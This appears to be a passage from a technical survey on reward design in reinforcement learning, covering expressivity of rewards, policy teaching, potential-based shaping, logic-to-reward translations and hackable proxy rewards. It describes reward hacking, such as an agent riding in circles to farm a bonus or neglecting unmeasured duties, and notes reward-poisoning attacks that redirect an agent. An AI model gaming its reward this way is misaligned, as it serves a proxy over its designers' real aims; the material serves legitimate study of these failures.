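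For some sets of policies, no suitable reward exists, and the program correctly reports this. One example is the grid task "always move in the same direction", for which the designer accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, every direction is optimal in every square, so zigzagging is optimal too. The smallest example has two states and two actions, and the designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, so is using the same action in both states. Adding the previous direction to the state would fix the grid example, and reward machines add this kind of history systematically.

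Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. Any mixture of optimal policies is therefore optimal too. No reward of this kind can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would do just as well.

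Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If every policy visits every state, the mixing rule implies that two policies can be the only optimal ones exactly when they differ in a single state, which is true of one pair in ten. Among sets of three policies, only about one in 790 can be the only optimal policies.

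In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues applied the method to a textbook grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways and one square contains a fire. They chose two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them under the constructed reward. Under the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. They regard the usual reward as expressing a different task rather than as defective, and attribute the faster learning to the knowledge that the designer put into the constructed reward.

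### Looser requirements, and more than one environment

Some of these failures occur because acceptable policies are required to tie. Abel and colleagues also study a looser requirement, that every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, even if some acceptable policies beat others. In the example with two states, suppose the designer accepts every policy except taking the second action in both. No reward meets the strict requirement, but the designer can meet the looser one by giving a higher reward for the first action in each state. The task of using each action exactly once remains impossible. If the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat both unacceptable ones.

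*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves this case by using several rewards, each with a minimum return, instead of one. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum. In the alternating example with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of times the agent takes the second action is 0 if it never takes it, about 4.7 or 5.3 if it takes it in only one state, and 10 if it takes it in both. The minimum for one reward keeps this number at 2 or above, and the minimum for another keeps it at 8 or below, so only the two acceptable policies meet both.

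Miura proves that such rewards can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, as long as no acceptable policy has the same counts as an unacceptable one. Each deterministic policy's counts are a corner of the region of achievable counts, and a flat cut can always remove one corner without touching the others. In the worst case, the separation requires one reward for every unacceptable policy.

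The result does not extend to agents that randomise. An agent that tosses a coin in each state uses the same action in both states half the time, yet its discounted counts equal the average of those of the two acceptable policies, so it meets any set of minimums that both policies meet. The result also applies only to agents that satisfy constraints, which excludes ordinary reward maximisers.

Abel and colleagues move from optimality towards dominance by asking for one reward that works in several known environments. The designer combines the constraints from all of them into one linear program, which may have no solution even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In their two-room example, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other room in one environment, and the effects are reversed in the second. The designer wants action 1 in the first room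 and action 2 in the second. That policy leads the agent to stay in the first room in one environment and in the second room in the other. A reward that depends only on the room would therefore have to be higher in the first room to work in one environment and higher in the second room to work in the other.

In this example, a designer who can see the agent's actions does not need to know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. A reward of 0 for the right action in each room and −1 for the wrong one works in both environments. Abel and colleagues infer that the designer does need to know this, but their inference assumes that the reward cannot depend on actions.

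### Margins and the cost of changing a reward

The cleaning robot's margin of 0.1 over fixed delays disappears once the policy set includes randomised policies. The return of a robot that cleans with probability p at each step falls short of the maximum by only

0.1 × (1 − p)/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

But the fraction in this expression is the expected discounted number of steps that the robot spends waiting, and 0.1 is the penalty for each such step. A robot whose return is within 0.01 of the maximum therefore waits for an expected discounted total of at most 0.1 steps. Similarly, in any known environment, if every wrong action carries a penalty of at least ε, a policy's return falls short of the maximum by at least ε times its expected discounted number of wrong actions. So even with no margin over randomised policies, a designer can know that a nearly optimal agent nearly always behaves as intended.

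Multiplying all rewards by 100 would raise the margin from 0.1 to 10, but it would not protect against errors in the transition probabilities, because the resulting errors in the returns would also grow by a factor of 100.

Checking a margin against deterministic policies requires only a short list of comparisons. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that, in environments where the agent keeps revisiting every state, a policy beats all other deterministic policies by ε if and only if it beats by ε each fringe policy, meaning each policy that differs from it in one state. A designer applying such a result has to be careful about what counts as a state. If the robot's state is only "dirty" or "clean", its only alternative is to wait forever, and the margin is 1. The margin of 0.1 applies only if the state also includes a clock, so that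 the robot can wait once and then clean.

Policy teaching is the problem of finding the smallest change to an existing reward that makes a target policy optimal by a chosen margin. Suppose the robot earns 1 for removing the dirt but also, to save battery, 0.15 for every step it waits in front of the dirt. Waiting forever returns 1.5, so the robot never cleans. For cleaning at once to beat a one-step delay by 0.1, the tenth of the cleaning reward that the delay loses to discounting must exceed the waiting reward by 0.1. Cutting the waiting reward to 0 achieves this with a change of 0.15.

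A designer who can add rewards but not cut them has to raise the cleaning reward from 1 to 2.5. An increase of 0.5 would produce a tie. Achieving the margin requires a further increase of 1, because a robot that delays cleaning by one step still collects the extra reward and loses only a tenth of it.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) starts from a reward that makes the target policy optimal, then lowers the rewards for competing actions to create a margin. The margin adds at most the size of these reductions to the cost. In the example, cutting the waiting reward by 0.05 produces the tie, and cutting it by another 0.1 produces the margin. An attacker who wants to redirect someone else's agent has to solve the same problem, which is why the 2020 paper has "poisoning" in its title.

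### Rewards for several agents

With several agents, a promise of payment can change behaviour without costing anything, as in the example of the fast and slow services. Monderer and Tennenholtz give a general formula for the least that an outsider has to pay to make every agent's part in a desired outcome dominant. It is the sum of the most that each agent could gain by switching to another strategy while all the others comply. The payments promised for cases where other agents don't comply may be large, but nobody collects them.

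The price is zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Having the two agents use different services cost nothing because that outcome is an equilibrium. If both use the fast service, each earns 3 but could earn 4 by switching to the slow one, so the outsider has to pay each of them 1. At exactly this price, an agent that expects the other to comply is indifferent between the two services. Using the fast service is still dominant, because dominance requires a strict advantage in at least one case, and here the advantage comes when the other agent doesn't comply. The outsider would have to pay more to make an agent strictly prefer the fast service when the other complies.

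The result assumes that the outsider can observe the agents' actions and that the agents trust it to pay. For randomised strategies, the outsider would have to inspect each agent's program, because a single action does not reveal the probabilities the agent used to choose it. The calculation is harder when the outsider would accept any outcome from a given set. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a given budget is enough is then NP-hard.

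In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) extend reward design to Markov games, which are MDPs with several agents whose actions jointly determine the rewards and the next state. They study two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and look for the smallest change in rewards that makes a target pair of policies the only equilibrium from every state. Their algorithm solves an optimisation problem with linear constraints, then adds a small random perturbation to the result. The target policies can be randomised, whereas no reward for a single agent can make a randomised policy the only optimal one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move with equal probability is the only equilibrium, because an opponent can exploit any other mixture. This guarantee is weaker than dominance,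 because an equilibrium policy need not be the best response to every opponent. A player whose opponent always plays rock should play paper.

*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers games played once, with rewards restricted to a fixed list of values, such as a company's five performance grades. If the payoffs need not sum to zero, two values are enough to make each agent's target action strictly dominant. The designer gives each agent the higher value for its target action and the lower value for anything else, regardless of what the others do. This extends the single-agent method of directly rewarding the target action to every agent.

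In a two-player zero-sum game, Han and colleagues aim for a strict equilibrium, where either player would do worse by switching alone. The first player's payoff must therefore fall if that player deviates and rise if the second player does, which requires three payoff values, with the target's between the other two.

They also give an exact algorithm for finding the smallest such change to an existing game. For each value the target payoff could take, the algorithm moves every other payoff to the nearest permitted value that satisfies the inequalities, then keeps the result with the smallest total change. Earlier methods had to replace "greater than" with "greater by at least ε", but here the spacing of the permitted values already provides a margin. In tests on random zero-sum games with six actions per player and ten permitted values, the target was always the only Nash equilibrium, and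 the total changes were the same size as those from a slower general method.

This speed is compatible with Abel and colleagues' proof that reward design with a fixed list of values is NP-hard, because the two problems attach rewards to different things. In Abel and colleagues' proof, rewards attach to outcomes that many actions can lead to, so a single reward enters many comparisons at once. Han and colleagues let the designer set a separate payoff for every combination of actions. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations, and the designer has to set ten payoffs for each one. A designer who doesn't mind how much the payoffs change can ignore the combinations and reward each agent for its own action.

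## Proofs that hold whatever the transition probabilities are

The linear program for acceptable policies takes the transition probabilities as inputs, and a designer often cannot supply them. For example, nobody has measured how often the cleaning robot's brush slips on a carpet it has never cleaned. Engineers use reinforcement learning partly because the agent can find good behaviour by trial and error in an environment that nobody has modelled. The usual assumption is that the designer knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. Rewarding the right action directly does not solve this problem, because which action is right usually depends on which states it leads to.

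When a designer writes the reward before knowing the transition function (the full table of transition probabilities), a proof about the reward has to hold for every possible transition function. The class of environments in the definition of dominance is then as large as it can be for a given list of states and actions.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known results of this kind concern shaping, which means adding a bonus to the reward to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a very long time before reaching it, so designers also reward signs of progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The agent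 rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since it earned a bonus on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A bicycle must pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 to each forward move between positions raises its reward to 2, while a backward move still has a reward of −1. Riding straight to the goal now gives a total of 106 and ends the run. But the bicycle can also move back and forth between two positions forever, gaining 1 every two moves, so its total reward can grow without limit.

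Penalising every backward move by 3 as well fixes this. A forward move and a backward move then give a total reward of −2, as they did before the bonus.

### Bonuses that cancel over any run

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. The number might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

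γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Adding this bonus to any base reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition function is. The proof needs only addition.

1. Take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, its bonuses add up to (γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + ….
2. The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the next pair cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left.
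3. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 as the run continues. The bonuses over an endless run therefore total −Φ(s₀).
4. The agent does not choose its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Lines 1 to 3 don't depend on the transition probabilities, because the cancellation happens in each run separately. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this with a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to get from one place to another is the same along every path. According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already proved a version of the result in 1975.

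Line 4 is stronger than the theorem's usual statement, because shifting every return by the same amount preserves the whole ranking of policies and every margin between them. This holds in each environment separately, so a policy that dominates under the base reward also dominates under the shaped one. For example, persistent cleaning stays dominant for every success probability q, whatever potential the designer adds. Adding a potential also cannot make an intended policy dominant if it wasn't already.

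A loop of n steps that starts and ends at s₀ adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀). Without discounting this is 0, so the bicycle gains nothing by circling. With discounting, a loop can earn a positive bonus if the potential at s₀ is negative. If Φ(s₀) is −10 and γ is 0.9, a loop of two steps earns 1.9. The agent still has no reason to loop, because the two-step delay reduces the bonuses on the rest of the run from 10 to 8.1, and the total is still 10. The proof therefore shows that looping can't increase the agent's total bonus, but not that the loop itself earns nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) rejects the common claim that loops earn no bonus for this reason.

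Any bounded potential is safe, but some are more useful than others. The ideal potential is the return an optimal agent would get from each state, because the bonus then accounts for the long-term consequences of every move, which makes learning easy. Designers have to estimate this return, for instance from the distance to the goal. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of action values, adding the bonus has the same effect on its updates as starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. A poor estimate therefore affects only the speed of learning, because experience corrects the starting values.

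### Where a run ends

In practice, runs stop, so line 3 fails and the agent keeps the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ), whose size depends on where it stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. The designer gives the first a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10, and the state before them a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the first. It makes the same mistake at every discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

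The remedy is to count the potential as 0 in whichever state the run stops. Both bonuses in the example are then 0, and the second state is again better by 100. Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the bonus on the last move, but that does not work because the same difference in potential can arise one move before the end. The remedy also applies to time limits. If engineers cut off each run after 1,000 steps, the potential of the state at step 1,000 must count as 0 in that run, even though the state keeps its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it earlier.

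### When no other bonus is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any bonus that does not come from a potential changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of transition function and base reward. In outline, such a bonus gives different totals on two runs from the same state. An environment can let the agent choose between those runs, and a base reward can make the run with the smaller bonus slightly better, so that adding the bonus reverses the agent's optimal choice.

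The converse allows other bonuses to be harmless in some environments. For example, a bonus of 3 for each forward move is harmless if the bicycle cannot turn round. A designer who knows this can use the simpler bonus, but one who knows nothing about the dynamics has to use a potential.

Many designers know something about the transition probabilities, but not everything. The original proof allowed any state to follow any other, but the designer of a grid world knows that the agent can't jump from one corner to the opposite one, even without knowing where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that such knowledge often makes no difference. Potentials remain the only safe source of bonuses as long as, wherever two next states are possible, the unknown dynamics might let the agent choose between them.

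A designer who knows the exact transition probabilities has more freedom in choosing rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes reward functions that assign different rewards to the possible results of an action but give the same average reward for that action. If a cleaning attempt succeeds half the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 1 for every attempt. If the brush wears down and the success rate falls to one fifth, the first scheme gives an average reward of 0.4, while the second still gives 1.

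### Bonuses tied to actions instead of outcomes

The theorem requires the bonus to depend on the state the agent actually reaches. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who knows the dynamics could instead attach the bonus to the action, using the potential of the state that action normally leads to. The two versions give the same bonuses until the dynamics change.

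Suppose a robot stands between two rooms and will stay forever in whichever it enters. Entering the good room, on the left, earns a reward of 1, and entering the other earns 0. The good room has a potential of 10, every other state has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going left earns a bonus of 9, then a penalty of 1 for each later step in the good room. The discounted penalties add up to 9 and cancel the bonus, so going left returns 1 and going right returns 0.

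Now suppose somebody swaps the rooms. If the bonus follows the outcome, going right returns 1 and going left returns 0, as the designer wants. If the bonus of 9 is still attached to going left, going left returns 9, because the robot collects the bonus, enters the wrong room and never incurs the penalties. Going right returns −8, because the robot gets no bonus at the door but incurs the penalties afterwards.

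Fu and colleagues studied rewards that a program infers from an expert's behaviour. Such a program can easily infer a reward that has the training environment's dynamics built in and only tells the agent to copy the expert. They prove that if the true and inferred rewards both depend only on the state, and the inferred reward produces the optimal policy in one environment, then it does so under all dynamics. The proof requires a technical condition on that environment. It also assumes that agents value randomness in their own choices, so their policies contain more information about the reward. In their experiments with changed dynamics, state-only rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored the problem failed.

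They also state a converse, that any reward with the right optimal policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This can't be correct as stated, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state too, and by the shaping theorem its optimal policies stay the same under all dynamics.

### Bonuses that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but many current systems revise theirs as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if each move uses the potential in force when the agent left the old state and the one in force when it reached the new state. The terms then cancel as before. Bahrpeyma describes how this pairing can break in ordinary training software, which often stores past moves and trains on them again later. If the software updates the arrival term of a stored move to the latest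 potential but not the departure term, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both terms restores the fixed-potential form until the next revision, but the learner's reward then changes slightly with every revision.

Recent work extends the shaping theorem beyond potentials that depend only on the state. Designers often reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, but these novelty bonuses usually do not come from a potential. As Bahrpeyma reports, Forbes and colleagues (2025) correct the bonuses using the agent's own value estimates, so that an action that is worse under the base reward stays worse after the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, their method kept the benefit of the novelty bonus where earlier corrections lost it. But their guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, which the shaping theorem does not require. Lidayan and colleagues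 (2025) let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed so far. For agents that learn how to learn across many tasks, they prove that bonuses of this form, and no others, preserve which learning procedure is best.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) use models that process images and text to set the potential, based on judgements of which run looks better. The theorem makes this safer than asking the same model for a complete reward, because a badly chosen potential can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. However, the theorem does not guarantee fast learning. In earlier experiments with neural networks, Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, even though in theory the constant shifts every return equally.

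### Turning a logical goal into a reward

Shaping requires a base reward but does not provide one. Designers often find it easier to express a goal as a statement than as a reward, such as "eventually reach the goal", "never enter the fire" or "keep returning to the depot". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such statements about endless runs. Each state is labelled with the basic facts that hold in it, such as "at the goal". A policy's score is the probability that its run makes the statement true.

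Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, study when a reward can replace the statement. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable procedure that turns the states, actions, starting state, labels and statement into a reward. For every transition function, any policy that is optimal under this reward must also have the highest possible probability of making the statement true. The transition function is not an input to the procedure, so the same reward has to work for all transition functions.

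They prove that no discounted reward can do this for "eventually reach the goal". Their counterexample is a fork with two routes. The direct route reaches the goal at once with probability p and otherwise ends in a pit. The slow route leads to a waiting room, where at each step the robot stays put with probability w and otherwise reaches the goal. For any w below 1, the slow route eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

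1. The designer commits to a reward and a discount factor. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Suppose first that p and w are both 1. The direct route always succeeds and the slow route never does, so the direct route must have the higher return. Call the difference ε.
3. Because of discounting, there is a number of steps t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
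4. Now lower w very slightly, so that the robot will almost certainly still be in the waiting room after t steps. Whatever it earns on reaching the goal comes too late to raise the slow route's return by much more than ε/2. The direct route is still ahead.
5. Lower p as well, by so little that the direct route stays ahead.
6. The direct route now reaches the goal with probability p, which is below 1, and the slow route reaches it with probability 1. An agent that maximises the reward takes the direct route.

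For instance, let the reward be 1 on arrival, the discount factor 0.9, and p and w both 0.9. The direct route returns 0.9 and the slow route about 0.47, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts a 10% risk of the pit. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 lifts the slow route's return to about 0.91, so the agent takes the slow route. But if w is also 0.99, the slow route returns only about 0.50, and the agent takes the direct route again. For any discount factor, a large enough w has this effect. A designer who knew an upper bound on w could choose the discount factor accordingly, but Alur and colleagues note that some published methods prove only that a suitable discount factor exists, without showing how to compute it.

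More elaborate discounted rewards do not help, because the proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. A small change adapts the proof to statements such as "never enter the fire". Shaping doesn't help either, since it preserves the ranking that causes the problem. How serious this is depends on what the designer wants. "Eventually" expresses complete indifference to delay, but few designers are indifferent to it. The cleaning robot's designer, for example, wants delay to be penalised.

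### Average reward and the use of memory

A designer who doesn't mind delay can score policies by their long-run average reward per step, which no finite delay affects. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "eventually reach the goal" if the reward has some memory. They use a reward machine, a finite automaton that changes its internal state as the run proceeds and gives a reward that depends on its current state. For this task the machine needs two internal states. It gives 0 per step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 per step afterwards. A run that reaches the goal averages 1 and any other run averages 0, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of success. At the fork, with p at 0.9, the direct route scores 0.9 and the slow route scores 1. For "never enter the fire", the machine gives 1 per step until the agent enters the fire and 0 afterwards.

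Cleaning at once then ties with cleaning much later, as it does with a discount factor of 1. This matches "eventually clean the room", but it cannot express that the robot should hurry.

Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine whose only input is the labels can translate "keep returning to the depot" for all environments. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the depot. A robot that returns every 100 steps averages 0.01. A gamble that puts the robot at the depot forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise strands it elsewhere, averages 0.9. The robot therefore takes the gamble, although returning every 100 steps would satisfy the statement with certainty. A more complex machine might also reward recent visits, but its memory is finite, so in some environment the visits are so rare that they hardly affect the average.

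This left open whether a machine could succeed if it also took the agent's states and actions as input. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that it can. For every ω-regular objective, a reward machine with finite memory gives an optimality-preserving translation to average reward. These objectives are the conditions on endless runs that an automaton with finitely many states can check, and they include everything expressible in LTL.

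They show why memory is necessary with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay on the road, or drive to the station and then back. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits the station once and then stays on the road forever has the same long-run average as one that never visits, because a single trip doesn't change the average. So no such reward can make success the only optimum, even if the designer knows the dynamics perfectly. A reward machine solves the problem by counting visits as none, one or more than one. If it gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one and 0 otherwise, only a car that makes exactly one visit averages 1.

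For the general proof, Le and colleagues run the checking automaton alongside the environment and look for regions where the agent can stay forever while continuing to meet the objective. A reward of 1 for every step in such a region is not enough, because the agent might stay in a part of it where it never meets the objective. They therefore pick out smaller regions with one prescribed action in each state, and assign rewards so that a run averages 1 only if it eventually stays in one of these regions and follows the prescribed actions. The robot that returns to the depot every 100 steps now averages 1, since every step of its circuit follows those actions. Le and colleagues first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, and then extend the proof to designers who don't know which transitions are possible either.

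The translation determines which policies are best but not how soon an agent can find one. Le and colleagues give a learning algorithm that approaches the best policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. But no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with a chosen level of confidence, after a number of trials fixed in advance. In the fork, for example, a robot can't distinguish a minute chance of leaving the waiting room from no chance at all, however long it has watched.

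### The states, the actions and the labels

"Every transition function" means every way of setting the probabilities that a listed action leads from one listed state to another. The shaping theorem and the translations of Alur and Le therefore cover a robot whose brush slips or whose motor is worn, but not one that can take an unlisted action, such as tipping out its dustbin.

The translations also assume that the labels are correct. A reward machine for "eventually clean the room" gives a reward of 1 per step forever once the label "clean" appears. On a real robot, that label comes from a sensor, and if dust on the lens makes a dirty room look clean, the robot gets this reward even though the room is still dirty.

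Shaping has a similar weakness, because it preserves the optimal policies of the base reward whether or not the designer wanted them. If the optimal policy for the chess program rewarded for captures loses games, adding a potential that favours strong positions may speed up learning, but the optimal policy will still lose games.

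## Why an imperfect reward needs a small set of policies

Most rewards, like the chess program's reward for captures, are proxies for what the designer wants. For example, a traffic engineer who wants short journeys might reward high average speed. An inexact proxy is good enough if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. Whether a designer can guarantee this depends mainly on how many policies the guarantee has to cover.

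### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if some policy in the set has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie in either return doesn't count as a conflict between the two rewards. If the pair is unhackable and the intended policy has a strictly higher proxy return than every alternative in the set, then no alternative has a higher true return.

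Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. Slightly wrong weights can also reverse a ranking. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning only the kitchen.

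These results cover only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin and clean the attic only if it lands heads. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, this policy returns 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen returns 0. Under the true reward the order is reversed, with returns of 0.5 and 1, so adding the coin-toss policy makes the proxy hackable even though neither reward has changed.

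### What happens when agents can randomise

Suppose policies a, b and c have true returns of 3, 1 and 0 and proxy returns of 3, 2 and 0. Both rewards rank a first, b second and c last. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between following a and c has an expected return of 1.5 under both rewards. This mix is better than b under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues show that such a mix exists for almost any pair of reward functions, provided the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of a run and follow it throughout.

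1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. In the example these are a and c.
2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability p and the worst otherwise. As p goes from 0 to 1, each return rises in a straight line from its lowest value to its highest.
3. Every policy therefore has the same true return as one of these mixes and the same proxy return as one of them. Policy b matches the mix with p = 1/3 under the true reward and the mix with p = 2/3 under the proxy.
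4. If the two values of p differ, any mix between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the rewards are hackable after all.
5. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies alike.

Agents that choose afresh at every step can't always form these mixes. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin at each step wanders back and forth instead of picking one direction and keeping to it. For these agents, Skalse and colleagues treat a policy's discounted visit counts as the coordinates of a point. Because return is linear in these counts, policies with equal returns lie on a flat slice of the space. Each reward, true or proxy, has its own family of parallel slices. If the two families are tilted relative to each other, a small step from some policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they are parallel,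 the two rewards give all policies either the same order or exactly opposite orders.

The small step has to end at a policy in the set, so the theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On any such set, and for any transition function, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies the same way. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number or adding a shaping bonus is safe, but leaving out a minor consideration generally isn't.

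The theorem still applies if a designer considers only good policies, on the grounds that training will discard the bad ones. The policies whose return is within any fixed positive distance of the best contain an open set. So do the nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action at least 99% of the time in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem differently, and its proof also covers a correct reward combined with a wrong transition model.

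### Finite sets of policies

The deterministic policies of a finite MDP form a finite set, so one policy can't be changed into another by arbitrarily small steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite policy set, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every comparison between policies. Each comparison must become a tie before it reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ranks some policies as equal but doesn't reverse any comparison.

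*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this proof also needs the policies' visit counts not to all lie on a single line. With only two policies, a reward can rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking, or tie them, and a tie makes the reward trivial. The same happens with a, c and any mixes of the two, because a reward that ties one pair ties them all. If the counts of a, b and c don't lie on a line, a proxy can give them returns of 3, 0 and 0, and that proxy is unhackable.

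This result is of limited use to a designer because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. It shows that unhackable proxies exist, but not that any particular proxy is unhackable. There may also be few unhackable proxies to choose from. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the four deterministic policies, and that any reward function that gives three of the policies equal value gives all four equal value.

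A proxy can be hackable or unhackable on an infinite set of policies that contains no open set. The proxy with returns of 3, 0 and 0 for a, b and c is unhackable if the set consists of a and every mix of b and c, since all those mixes have a proxy return of 0. If the set also includes a policy that follows a 10% of the time and c otherwise, that policy returns 0.3 under both rewards. The proxy is then hackable, because it ranks this policy above b, whose true return of 1 is higher.

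### How much a reversal costs

Any reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small it is and however far from the optimum. With proxy returns of 3, 2 and 0, an agent that fully maximises the proxy still chooses a, the best policy under the true reward. Every mix of the three policies with a proxy return of at least 2.9 has a true return of at least 2.8. Reversals occur among these mixes, but none lowers the true return by more than 0.2.

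Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence of hackability even if training would never find that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine settings and found that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

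The theorem therefore rules out a proof that every improvement in the proxy is harmless. A designer can still try to prove that the policy with the highest proxy return is good, but economists have an argument that such proofs will often fail too.

### Effort that the reward does not measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate how workers shift effort towards duties that are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may produce more pieces of lower quality or take poor care of the machines. In most of the analysis, the burden on a worker depends only on total effort, so a stronger incentive for one duty draws effort away from the others. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage, even when good measures of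 output are available and workers respond strongly to incentives.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this argument to reward functions. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. The designer may therefore do better to reward the measurable part less strongly than they could. This advice transfers only partly to artificial agents, because weakening the reward helps only if something else also guides the agent. A teacher on a fixed wage may still care about teaching, but an agent with a constant reward and no other aim has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

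*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* models an agent motivated partly by the reward and partly by the designer's true objective. For example, a robot has 10 minutes to divide between vacuuming, which a sensor measures, and watering plants, which nothing measures. The value of each task to the designer is the square root of the minutes spent on it, so the designer would want 5 minutes on each, for a total value of 4.47. If half the robot's motivation comes from the reward, vacuuming counts in full and watering counts half, so the robot vacuums for 8 minutes and waters for 2. The total value falls by about 5%, to 4.24. A robot motivated only by the reward never waters the plants, and the total falls to 3.16.

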